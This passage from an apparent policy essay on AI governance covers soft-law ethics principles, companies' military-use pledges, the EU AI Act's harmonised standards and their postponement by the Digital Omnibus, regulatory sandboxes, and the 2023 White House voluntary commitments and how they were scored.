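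Treaties with inspectors have worked better, though none perfectly. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) take the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons as precedents for a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train AI. They would track advanced chips from the factory to the data centre, license their use and audit the results, because an agreement that nobody can check "invites covert circumvention". One of them belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to such training. The older agreements give the proposal a sound basis, but its authors do not assume that governments have the political will to carry it out. Those agreements took years to negotiate, among states that had already seen what the weapons could do.

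## Ethics principles and soft law, 2016 to 2022

Around 2016, governments, companies and professional societies began to publish many sets of principles for AI. IEEE, an engineering society that also writes technical standards, started its ethics project that year. In 2017 AI researchers met at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975, and agreed on 23 principles. Google, Microsoft and IBM announced their own lists. In 2019 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted a set of principles, and an expert group of the European Commission issued guidelines that later shaped the EU's AI Act. By June 2020 the group AlgorithmWatch's online inventory of such documents had more than 150 entries, according to Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*.

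The lists had much in common. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compared 21 major guidelines (22 in the 2020 journal version) and found that 17 covered privacy, 17 accountability and 17 fairness. They differed more in length, with Microsoft's principles at 75 words and IEEE's at more than 100,000. Hagendorff's claim that none of the guidelines discusses existential threats from AI is slightly overstated, because the Asilomar principles ask for planning against catastrophic and existential risks. But most of the guideline writers were thinking about biased or opaque software, not anything like today's frontier models.

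Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University led the fullest count of soft law from this period, a scoping review, or broad search meant to map a field. They found 634 soft law programmes on AI governance that had appeared by the end of 2019, the earliest from 2001, and labelled them using up to 107 variables and themes. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that about 90% dated from 2017 to 2019 and that public bodies had created 36%. *Soft law 2.0*, another account of the project, counts 344 recommendations or strategies, 158 sets of principles and 60 standards, but only 12 voluntary moratoria or bans.

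About 30% of the programmes, or roughly 190, publicly mentioned an enforcement or implementation mechanism, and even staff training or an internal committee counted. The true share could differ somewhat, because some organisations may have had procedures they didn't publish and the team searched mainly in English. But outsiders have little reason to trust a promise if the organisation doesn't explain how it will keep it.

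### The case for soft law

Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave several reasons why governments struggle to regulate AI. The technology spans many industries and the jurisdictions of many agencies, and no agency is responsible for some of the concerns about it, such as mass unemployment or superintelligent machines. AI also develops faster than governments can make rules, and governments hesitate to slow their own industries while other countries compete with them. Marchant concluded that comprehensive regulation would not arrive for some time unless a disaster provoked it, and that a law passed in response to a disaster would probably be poorly suited to AI.

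Officials had reasoned similarly about earlier technologies. In a Carnegie Council podcast (2021), Marchant recalled a private meeting about nanotechnology some 15 years earlier, at which every federal agency present expected to rely on soft law for the next decade. A regulation needs agreed definitions and measurement methods, and the agencies didn't have them yet.

Marchant then argues that soft law can fill the gap. An organisation can adopt or revise a guideline without the formal process an agency must follow. Several organisations can try different approaches at once, and a guideline can apply across borders. Legislators can then learn from the results and turn what works into law. Marchant's example is a 2018 California resolution supporting the Asilomar principles, but it is a weak example because supporting a principle doesn't oblige anyone to follow it.

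Finally, Marchant answers the objection that companies can ignore soft law. Besides the journals, insurers and courts already described, he lists other possible enforcers: research funders, business partners that insist on certification, and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency. The commission can act against deceptive business practices, so it could pursue a company that publicly committed to a code and then disregarded it.

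These enforcement methods work only if the company needs something from the enforcer or has promised something definite. The largest AI developers pay for their own research, so funders have as little power over them as journals do. The threat of a deception case also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because a company can be caught breaking a precise promise much more easily.

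Marchant acknowledges most of soft law's weaknesses. He writes that the "good guys" comply while the "bad guys" do not, that the wording is often too vague for anyone to measure compliance, and that some organisations use soft law to look as if they are dealing with a problem. He calls it a second-best solution. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021), introducing a journal issue drawn from his project, disclose that the project received funding from the Charles Koch Foundation. The foundation is known to prefer light regulation, but the project's best-known result, that most programmes had no visible means of enforcement, is unfavourable to soft law.

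In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022), a paper for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Adam Thierer describes soft law as the "new normal". He argues that Congress has little time for technology bills and passes the difficult questions to agencies, which are also overwhelmed. He adds that hardly anyone revisits a rule once it exists, citing a survey by the consultancy Deloitte which found that 68% of federal regulations had never been updated and another 17% had been updated only once.

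Driverless cars are the main example. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation hinted that it might approve the vehicles, and perhaps even changes to their software, in advance. A year later it issued recommended practices instead, which it updated in numbered versions. Congress kept failing to pass a national law that both parties broadly agreed was necessary. Marchant expects soft law to provide much of the governance until legislation catches up. Thierer doubts that it will, and relies on lawsuits, recalls and action against deceptive claims to deal with harm after it happens.

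The Deloitte figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rule that nobody has updated may still work well. Soft law can go stale too. South Korea began a robot ethics charter in 2007, and Marchant found in 2019 that no final version had appeared online. More importantly, Thierer makes an exception for irreversible or catastrophic harms, where he thinks precautionary rules are easiest to justify, and frontier developers describe some of their own risks in those terms. His argument is therefore fairly persuasive for driverless cars but much less so for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since a lawsuit afterwards would be little use.

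### Flexible duties with legal force

Coglianese and Crum agree with advocates of soft law that detailed rules suit AI badly, but they would make risk management a legal duty. They compare a fixed rule to a guardrail, which works only if the regulator knows where the road goes. For example, if a regulator forbids developers to use any data on race, a model may still learn from postcodes to discriminate by race, and the ban may stop the developer from checking whether it does.

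They prefer a leash, which allows movement while someone holds the other end. The law would require each company to plan for the dangers of its own systems. It could also require adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and let outside auditors inspect the records. The requirements would be stricter for systems that could do more damage or had already caused trouble. A few fixed rules could remain where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details to someone who asks how to harm themselves.

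Coglianese and Crum discuss a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what she was. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. But assigning a person to oversee a system doesn't guarantee that the person will pay attention. The company already had a human overseer in the car, who was allegedly watching television on her phone.

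The two authors see the same danger in individual companies, which they warn may "go through the motions" and produce plans only for show without continuing supervision. Their proposal therefore needs regulators or auditors who understand the systems well enough to recognise an empty plan. It would at least bind unwilling companies, as the state planning laws on toxic chemicals did.

### The ethicists' objections

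Ethical principles do affect what people do in medicine. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) observes that lists of AI principles had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. He does not expect them to work as well in AI development, because it lacks the supports that medicine's principles depend on.

A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get better, and the doctor has a duty to put the patient's interests first. Employees of an AI company owe their main duty to its shareholders, and the people its software affects may not be its customers. For example, a court may buy a system that scores defendants, who have no say in the purchase.

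Medicine has also had a long time to learn from its failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazis' experiments on prisoners. The Belmont Report of 1978 followed, among other abuses, the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Hospitals and professional bodies have since developed ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents for applying general principles to particular cases. A developer who wants to make a system "fair" has no such help and must choose between conflicting definitions of fairness.

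Finally, a doctor who behaves badly can lose the right to practise or face a court. Nobody needs a licence to build an AI model, and *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which takes up Mittelstadt's comparison, raises the question of who in AI could be held to such standards.

This last support probably matters most. Doctors had the Hippocratic Oath for more than two thousand years, and it did not prevent the Tuskegee syphilis study. Research on human subjects changed after Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, which made ethics review a condition of federal funding. Mittelstadt would count AI principles a success if they led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards the people affected.

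Supporters of soft law propose substitutes for the profession that AI development lacks. Marchant suggests that company boards set up ethics committees and that universities make compliance with guidelines part of a researcher's annual evaluation. Technical standards would turn the principles into procedures. IEEE was preparing 14 of them, all due by the end of 2021, but it did not publish the one on algorithmic bias until January 2025. Marchant also thinks some vagueness is unavoidable when a technology has so many uses. He is right about a document meant for everyone who uses AI, but a company writing for its own products could be much more precise.

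Hagendorff criticizes the weak enforcement of ethics guidelines. His short answer to whether they affect decisions is "No, most often not". A company that breaks them risks some embarrassment or, at worst, losing its membership of a professional body. He relies mostly on argument, but his view has some experimental support. In 2018 McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas. Those who had first seen the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society of computer scientists, did not answer significantly differently from the rest.

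*Soft law 2.0* largely accepts the point about enforcement and proposes to build incentives and mechanisms into every programme from the start. A programme might have a budget, a senior executive responsible for it and an outside body to verify the results. Gutierrez said in the Carnegie Council podcast that organisations had followed soft law because they expected binding law if they refused, hoped to prevent binding law, or gained something directly. The American video game industry, for instance, created its age ratings to keep Congress from imposing labels.

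Hagendorff also accuses companies of using guidelines to persuade legislators that no law is necessary. The soft-law school lists the same motive among the reasons guidelines succeed, so the two sides agree about why many companies take part. They disagree about whether the public gets a good enough rule in exchange. With video games it may well do, because any parent can read the label, but outsiders usually can't see whether an AI developer followed its own principles. Relying on this motive is also a problem because a company that complies out of fear of legislation has less reason to continue if its good conduct persuades legislators to drop the bill.

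The charge of "ethics washing" goes further: that companies publish principles to appear responsible while changing nothing. Mittelstadt finds a version of this charge "difficult to dismiss", since the documents had produced so few specific recommendations. Marchant conceded in the podcast that industry had earned much of the public's distrust, and that a company could no longer satisfy people by announcing principles on its own. He would give charities and other independent groups an equal say in writing the rules, and let outsiders check the results. Those changes would answer the charge, but a company that only wants to appear ethical can refuse to take part unless a law forces it to disclose its conduct, as federal law forced the chemical industry to disclose its emissions.

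### What companies did with their principles

By 2026, enough research had been done inside companies to test some of these claims. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. Every study had to involve people who worked on AI in industry. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied on interviews, 28 used surveys, and only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have written studies of this type.

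Early studies often found decoupling, meaning that a company's published principles had little connection with its engineers' daily work. Many developers had never tested a model for bias. Some had instructions to respond to public scandals, and ideally avoid them, rather than look for problems. Studies from 2023 onwards describe more specialist jobs, mandatory checklists and internal audits. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the field had come to take ethics more seriously. So some of the principles of the late 2010s had substance, or at least some companies later gave them more.

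But more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than building and releasing AI. Staff had to fit their tests into the product team's timetable, which often left time for only a superficial check, and managers resisted when the work would delay a launch. More than 100 studies found the available tools and guidelines too general to apply to real products.

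Deng and colleagues worry about what they call symbolic compliance, in which a company sets up the committees and paperwork that a regulator expects but keeps making the same decisions. Legal scholars had already described this in American employment law, where courts accepted personnel procedures as evidence that a company was trying to prevent discrimination, even if its treatment of staff had not changed. Coglianese and Crum fear that planning duties could lead to the same failure, which a law can encourage by rewarding the paperwork.

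The prospect of regulation led companies to write internal policies, create specialist jobs and spend money on oversight. Employees who wanted a larger budget for this work cited the EU's AI Act before its duties applied, and the argument was most effective in companies that already had strong legal departments. Existing law had a more mixed effect. Europeans often traced their awareness of these issues to the EU's data protection rules, but in regulated fields such as finance and health care, some companies listed fairness testing as a requirement and assigned nobody with the skills to do it.

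The studies rely on what employees told researchers, and people who work on AI ethics have an interest in saying that they need more money and that regulation would help. The studies also contain far more about new policies and job titles than about products delayed or dropped, so it is hard to tell how much the companies gave up. Few of them deal with generative AI, and the reviewers call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, if companies act because they expect a law, postponing the law may undo some of its effect before it applies.

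### The ban on military work

Most principles are too vague to say for certain when a company has broken them. The bans on military work were more specific, so their history can be traced from beginning to end.

In 2017 Google joined the Pentagon's Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest in the spring of 2018, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven AI principles and a list of applications the company would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. A year later, Mittelstadt saw "some cause for hope" in the protests.

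At first, the pledge seems to have led Google to give up potential business. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

Google's pledge had always allowed military work that did not involve weapons, and the company gradually did more of it. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In December 2022 Google and three other companies won a shared Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Ordinary cloud computing is not a weapon, so neither deal clearly broke the pledge. But armed forces can use cloud services for many purposes, and critics had good reason to say Google was bypassing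 the pledge.

Google's competitors were the first to openly weaken their limits on military use. In January 2024 OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its prohibited uses, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. That December it announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of military equipment, to improve defences against drones. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors.

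Google deleted its list of forbidden AI applications in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, which leaves it free to consider almost any contract case by case.

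The direct payments were too small to explain the change. In July 2025 Google received a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million, less than 0.1% of its parent company Alphabet's 2024 revenue. The wish for larger government contracts, the war in Ukraine and rivalry with China are more plausible reasons. The employees, who were the only people who had ever enforced the ban, had also lost much of their power. Google had given way to their protests in 2018, but in April 2024 it dismissed about 50 of them after protests against the Israeli contract.

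In early 2026 Anthropic was already selling to the Pentagon, but it would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a measure designed for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. Within hours of the president's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks and said the agreement contained similar limits. In April, according to press reports, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for any lawful purpose.

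Voluntary limits on military use constrained Anthropic, at considerable cost, although the Pentagon quickly found other suppliers. In February, the same month it refused to drop those limits, the company withdrew its commitment to pause training. Keeping the limits put its government business at risk, while a pause could have left it behind its competitors in every market.

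## Technical standards and the postponed European duties, 2021 to 2026

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act to turn principles for AI into legal duties. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches. It requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from, for example, a program that sorts job applications, but it leaves most decisions about what such terms mean to documents that are easier to amend.

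### Broad duties and adjustable details

The Act bans a few uses of AI outright, such as some forms of social scoring. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if it has a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, education, credit or policing. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must manage the system's risks, check its training data, keep records, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, with duties that depend on the models' capabilities.

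*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels at which these duties take shape. For example, the statute requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. Standards, guidelines and further Commission acts explain what this involves for particular kinds of system. Developers then build features and tests to match, such as a trial of whether nurses notice when a program that ranks patients by urgency makes an obvious mistake. The lower two levels can change without a change to the statute.

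The Commission can also amend parts of the Act itself through delegated acts, which take effect unless the Council, where national governments sit, or the European Parliament objects. It can add uses to the high-risk list or change the amount of training computation above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk".

The EU has regulated many products like this since 1985. The law on toys, for instance, sets general safety requirements, and the standards supply the measurements. General wording was meant to outlast any particular technology. Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2024), in *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act*, cite a Swedish contracts law from 1915 that still works today. They think a law on AI has to be flexible, but that flexibility makes it less predictable. A company can't work out from the statute alone what it will have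 to do, nor can a rejected job applicant work out what to demand.

Lawmakers had to supplement the Act's general wording before the Act passed. The 2021 proposal regulated systems mainly by their intended use, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had no particular intended use, so lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are now causing similar trouble. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that accuracy is a good measure of an agent's performance. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation, failures that are hard to express as an accuracy score. They also point out that, under the Act, a person should be able to halt a high-risk system with a "stop" button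 or something similar, which is of little use once an agent has done something irreversible. A new standard could provide a better measure of performance, but the assumption that a person can intervene in time is part of the statute, which is much harder to change.

### How a European standard gains legal force

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that gives those who follow it a legal presumption of compliance. In February 2026 the European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The main steps are these:

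1. The Commission sends a request to one or more recognised standards organisations. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards bodies, and sent the first request in May 2023, before the Act had passed.
2. A technical committee drafts the standard. CEN and CENELEC had founded one for AI, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Commission officials attend and explain the law, but they neither draft nor vote.
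3. The national bodies invite public comments on the draft. The committee revises it, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks whether the approved text covers what the Act and the request demand.
5. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the *Official Journal*, where the EU publishes its laws. Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities must then presume that a system which follows the standard meets the duties the standard covers.

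A provider doesn't have to follow a harmonised standard, but if it uses its own method, it has to show that the method satisfies the Act. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply unless the authorities find a fault. This presumption matters more because the Act doesn't require official approval before a sale. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most providers assess their own systems, with outside assessors required only in limited circumstances.

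The first standard to complete all five steps was EN 18286. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures, responsibilities and records a company uses to control its work on AI. JTC 21's draft went to the national bodies in October 2025, and they approved it in June 2026. The Commission cited it in October 2026, more than three years after its first request. The other standards were still in development then, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that is kept up to date.

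Even a finished standard may leave open the hardest question, which is how well a system must perform before a company may sell it. On accuracy, Gardhouse and colleagues expect general metrics and methods but no required threshold. A hiring program that wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten and another that wrongly rejects one in a hundred could in principle both conform, provided their makers measured the errors properly and justified the result.

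### Who sits on the committee

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so the experts on JTC 21 are in effect helping to write the law. The public can't easily find out who they are, because only people with access to an internal platform can see the committee's membership list. The list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

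Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in its own count that 78 of the 143 members, or 55%, represented companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) contains figures of 16% for academics and 9% for civil society.

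The campaigners' main objection, in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), is that earlier harmonised standards covered technical matters such as machine safety or chemicals in toys, while those for the AI Act must also cover fundamental rights and fairness. This objection is serious because engineers have no special authority to choose between conflicting definitions of fairness, whereas a chemist can measure how much lead a toy contains.

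The Commission replies that the work needs people who know how companies build AI, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. If it applied the conflict-of-interest rules that bind its own expert groups, no company that sells AI could take part. It also cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, though it admits that it has no official statistics. This count is hard to compare with the campaigners' count, since some of the independents may be consultants whom the campaigners counted with industry.

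Groups outside the technology industry have some influence. A small-business association leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. But drafting takes years of meetings, and a large company can pay staff to attend them all. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process remain obstacles for consumer groups and trade unions, even with EU grants. Slow drafting probably adds to the influence of the largest companies.

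The Commission's review is a limited check on the committee. In February 2025 about a dozen officials examined all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard and write its own "common specifications" instead, but it can't rewrite the technical content of a standard that meets the law's aims.

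Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, about the secrecy of the process. In November 2026 she found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of the standards meaningful, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. Her decision is reassuring about the procedure, but it is too early to be reassured about the standards themselves, because only one was in force when she decided.

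### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Companies that wanted an AI standard did not have to wait for JTC 21. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) mentions a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and reports that companies are unsure which rules to follow. Two of the best-known standards come from outside the European system.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, was the first international standard for managing AI. A company that adopts it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An independent auditor can then check the records, interview staff and issue a certificate. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025.

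Such a certificate is fairly good evidence that a company has a process for dealing with AI risks and follows it, but it can't show that a particular model is safe. The auditor doesn't have to test any model, and a certified company could release a dangerous one after a careful, well-documented decision to accept the risk.

The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system, but decided it could not because it found fundamental differences in purpose and in the meaning of "risk". ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights. A profitable lending program that discriminates unnoticed may be a small risk in ISO's sense unless someone sues, but a large one under the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies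 to assess effects on individuals and society, but gives them considerable freedom in deciding how to respond. The decision suggests that industry does not always get what it wants, because accepting the standard would have saved money for companies that were already certified.

NIST, the American government's measurement and standards agency, published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and free, and it divides risk management into four functions. An organisation should *govern* its use of AI with clear responsibilities, *map* where a system will operate and whom it could harm, *measure* the risks, and *manage* them in order of importance. A 2024 supplement on generative AI adds risks such as help with making chemical or biological weapons.

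The NIST framework deals more directly with the model than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because measuring normally involves testing. But NIST lets each organisation choose the tests and decide how much risk is acceptable, and it doesn't certify anyone. If a company says it follows the framework, outsiders have only its word for it unless it also publishes the results.

American guidance of this kind is also easy for a new government to change. In 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to write further guidelines for safe and secure AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that July his administration recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. A company can conscientiously follow either version of the framework and still not know whether its newest model could help someone make a weapon, because finding that out requires testing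 the model.

### The missed deadlines and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission asked for the European standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date and then the extended deadline of August 2025. The Commission missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. That month it told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay to the standards and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

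The Commission had already proposed a postponement in November 2025, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under its proposal, the duties would have begun some months after the standards or other aids were ready, or on fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates. This was sensible, because otherwise delays in the committee would have kept postponing the law, and some of the committee's members work for companies that the law will bind. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

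| Provision | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
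| At least one regulatory sandbox in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI for "nudification" and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The case for the delay is that companies can't follow standards that don't exist. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies need the standards and guidelines before the duties begin, to turn the legal requirements into everyday procedures. Without them, a small company would have had to pay lawyers to guess what the Act required, and perhaps rebuild its product if the standard turned out to be different. Authorities would also have had trouble deciding whom to penalise. The headline of Clancy (2026), *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, indicates that banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, welcomed the postponement.

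The first argument against the postponement is that the duties are in the statute and the standards were always optional. A company could have tested its hiring program for bias in August 2026 and recorded the results without any help from JTC 21. People whom such programs reject will wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly, so a later start exempts more systems. Companies that prepared on time also spent money that their slower competitors saved.

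Other critics think the Act demands too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU postponed its demands on high-risk systems, which she sees as excessive, without fixing them.

Some delay was hard to avoid by the summer of 2026, but it did not have to cover nearly every duty. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for duties that hardly depend on a technical standard, such as registering high-risk systems in the EU's database, and postponed only those that do depend on one, such as the accuracy requirements. The amendment weakened the safeguard and may also have deprived employees of an argument for larger responsible-AI budgets.

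The delay matters less for frontier models, because the duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on schedule in August 2026. By October it had not requested a harmonised standard for those models. It points their developers to a voluntary code of practice instead, but European Parliament Research notes that only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity.

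The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some appeared to show children. The Commission's proposal had not dealt with the problem, so Parliament and the Council added a ban. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the ban covers intimate or sexual content that AI generates without consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. It took effect on 2 December 2026.

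In this case fixed law arrived faster than the flexible standards. The lawmakers had some advantages because a suitable bill was already going through Parliament, the harm was obvious, and hardly anyone was willing to defend it. They also didn't need to agree on how much harm was acceptable, the sort of question that slows the standards committee down.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to speed up European standard-setting in general. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the proposal aims to cut the average time from six years to four, partly through clearer deadlines and wider use of technical specifications from other organisations.

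### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Under the AI Act, the company and the national authority first agree on a plan for what the company will test and how. The authority gives advice along the way and can stop the work if it finds serious risks that the company can't reduce. At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use as evidence that it complies with the Act. A company that follows the plan and the advice in good faith won't be fined for breaking the Act during the tests, but it remains liable for any damage it causes.

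Regulators are also meant to learn from sandboxes. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that nobody can remove all the uncertainty from a law like the AI Act in advance, and that some of it is useful, because developers and officials find out what a general duty means by trying to apply it to a real system. They warn against fixing the details too early. This is a reasonable defence of vague duties if somebody is applying them, but a general postponement makes that less likely.

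There is little evidence yet about results under the Act. Spain started early with a pilot that admitted 12 high-risk systems in 2025, and that December it published 16 practical guides based partly on the pilot. Companies outside the pilot can use these guides while they wait for the standards. It is less clear how the pilot changed the 12 systems.

Financial regulators have used sandboxes for longer than AI regulators have. Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche studied the one that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016 and found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering it. Investors evidently took admission as a good sign. The finding is encouraging for start-ups, but investor confidence is a poor measure of whether a product is safe for customers.

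The largest AI developers have less reason to join a sandbox, since they don't need a regulator's help to attract investors and already employ lawyers to interpret the Act. Under the new timetable, if a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a small company that makes hiring software will have only four months to test it there before the high-risk duties begin.

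## Promises made to governments, 2023 to 2026

While European committees were drafting standards, the American government asked AI companies for promises. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies meant to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later revoked Biden's main order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

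### The eight commitments and their scope

The companies promised to:

1. have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks (a practice called red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and all that a thief needs to run a copy;
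4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do, and what they should not be used for;
7. study the risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people to learn about it.

The July text's promises about models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This excluded every model the public was using that summer and any later model no better than GPT-4. In November 2023, for example, Inflection announced a model that it called the second most capable in the world. On a literal reading, Inflection had not promised to red-team it.

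When the second group signed, the White House changed the comparison to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This was stricter for companies behind the leaders, since each now had to apply the promises to its own next advance. But it still left out existing models and any new model weaker than the company's best, so it didn't cover the model that ran the free version of ChatGPT at the time.

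There is a case for limiting the promises to the most capable new models, because they are the most likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before. The limit makes less sense for the promise to mark AI-generated images, since a weaker model can also produce a convincing fake. That promise also covered only systems that a company introduced after developing a way to mark their output, and it set no deadline for developing one.

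### Scoring the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. It counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside tests.

The seventh commitment shows how the researchers turned wording into indicators. The companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and managing the risks of AI. The researchers made an indicator from each of the first four items and none from the last, which is hardly testable. Only Google and Inflection passed the first indicator, which required a company to identify its trust and safety team and publish something showing that the team had adequate resources or the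 authority to deal with risks.

The promise to protect children was harder to judge. The White House had never defined what it required, so the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did something else that worked against that goal. Meta received the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

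| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | What lay behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every listed risk |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | All 16 companies had joined a forum, but only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they shared private information with the government |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
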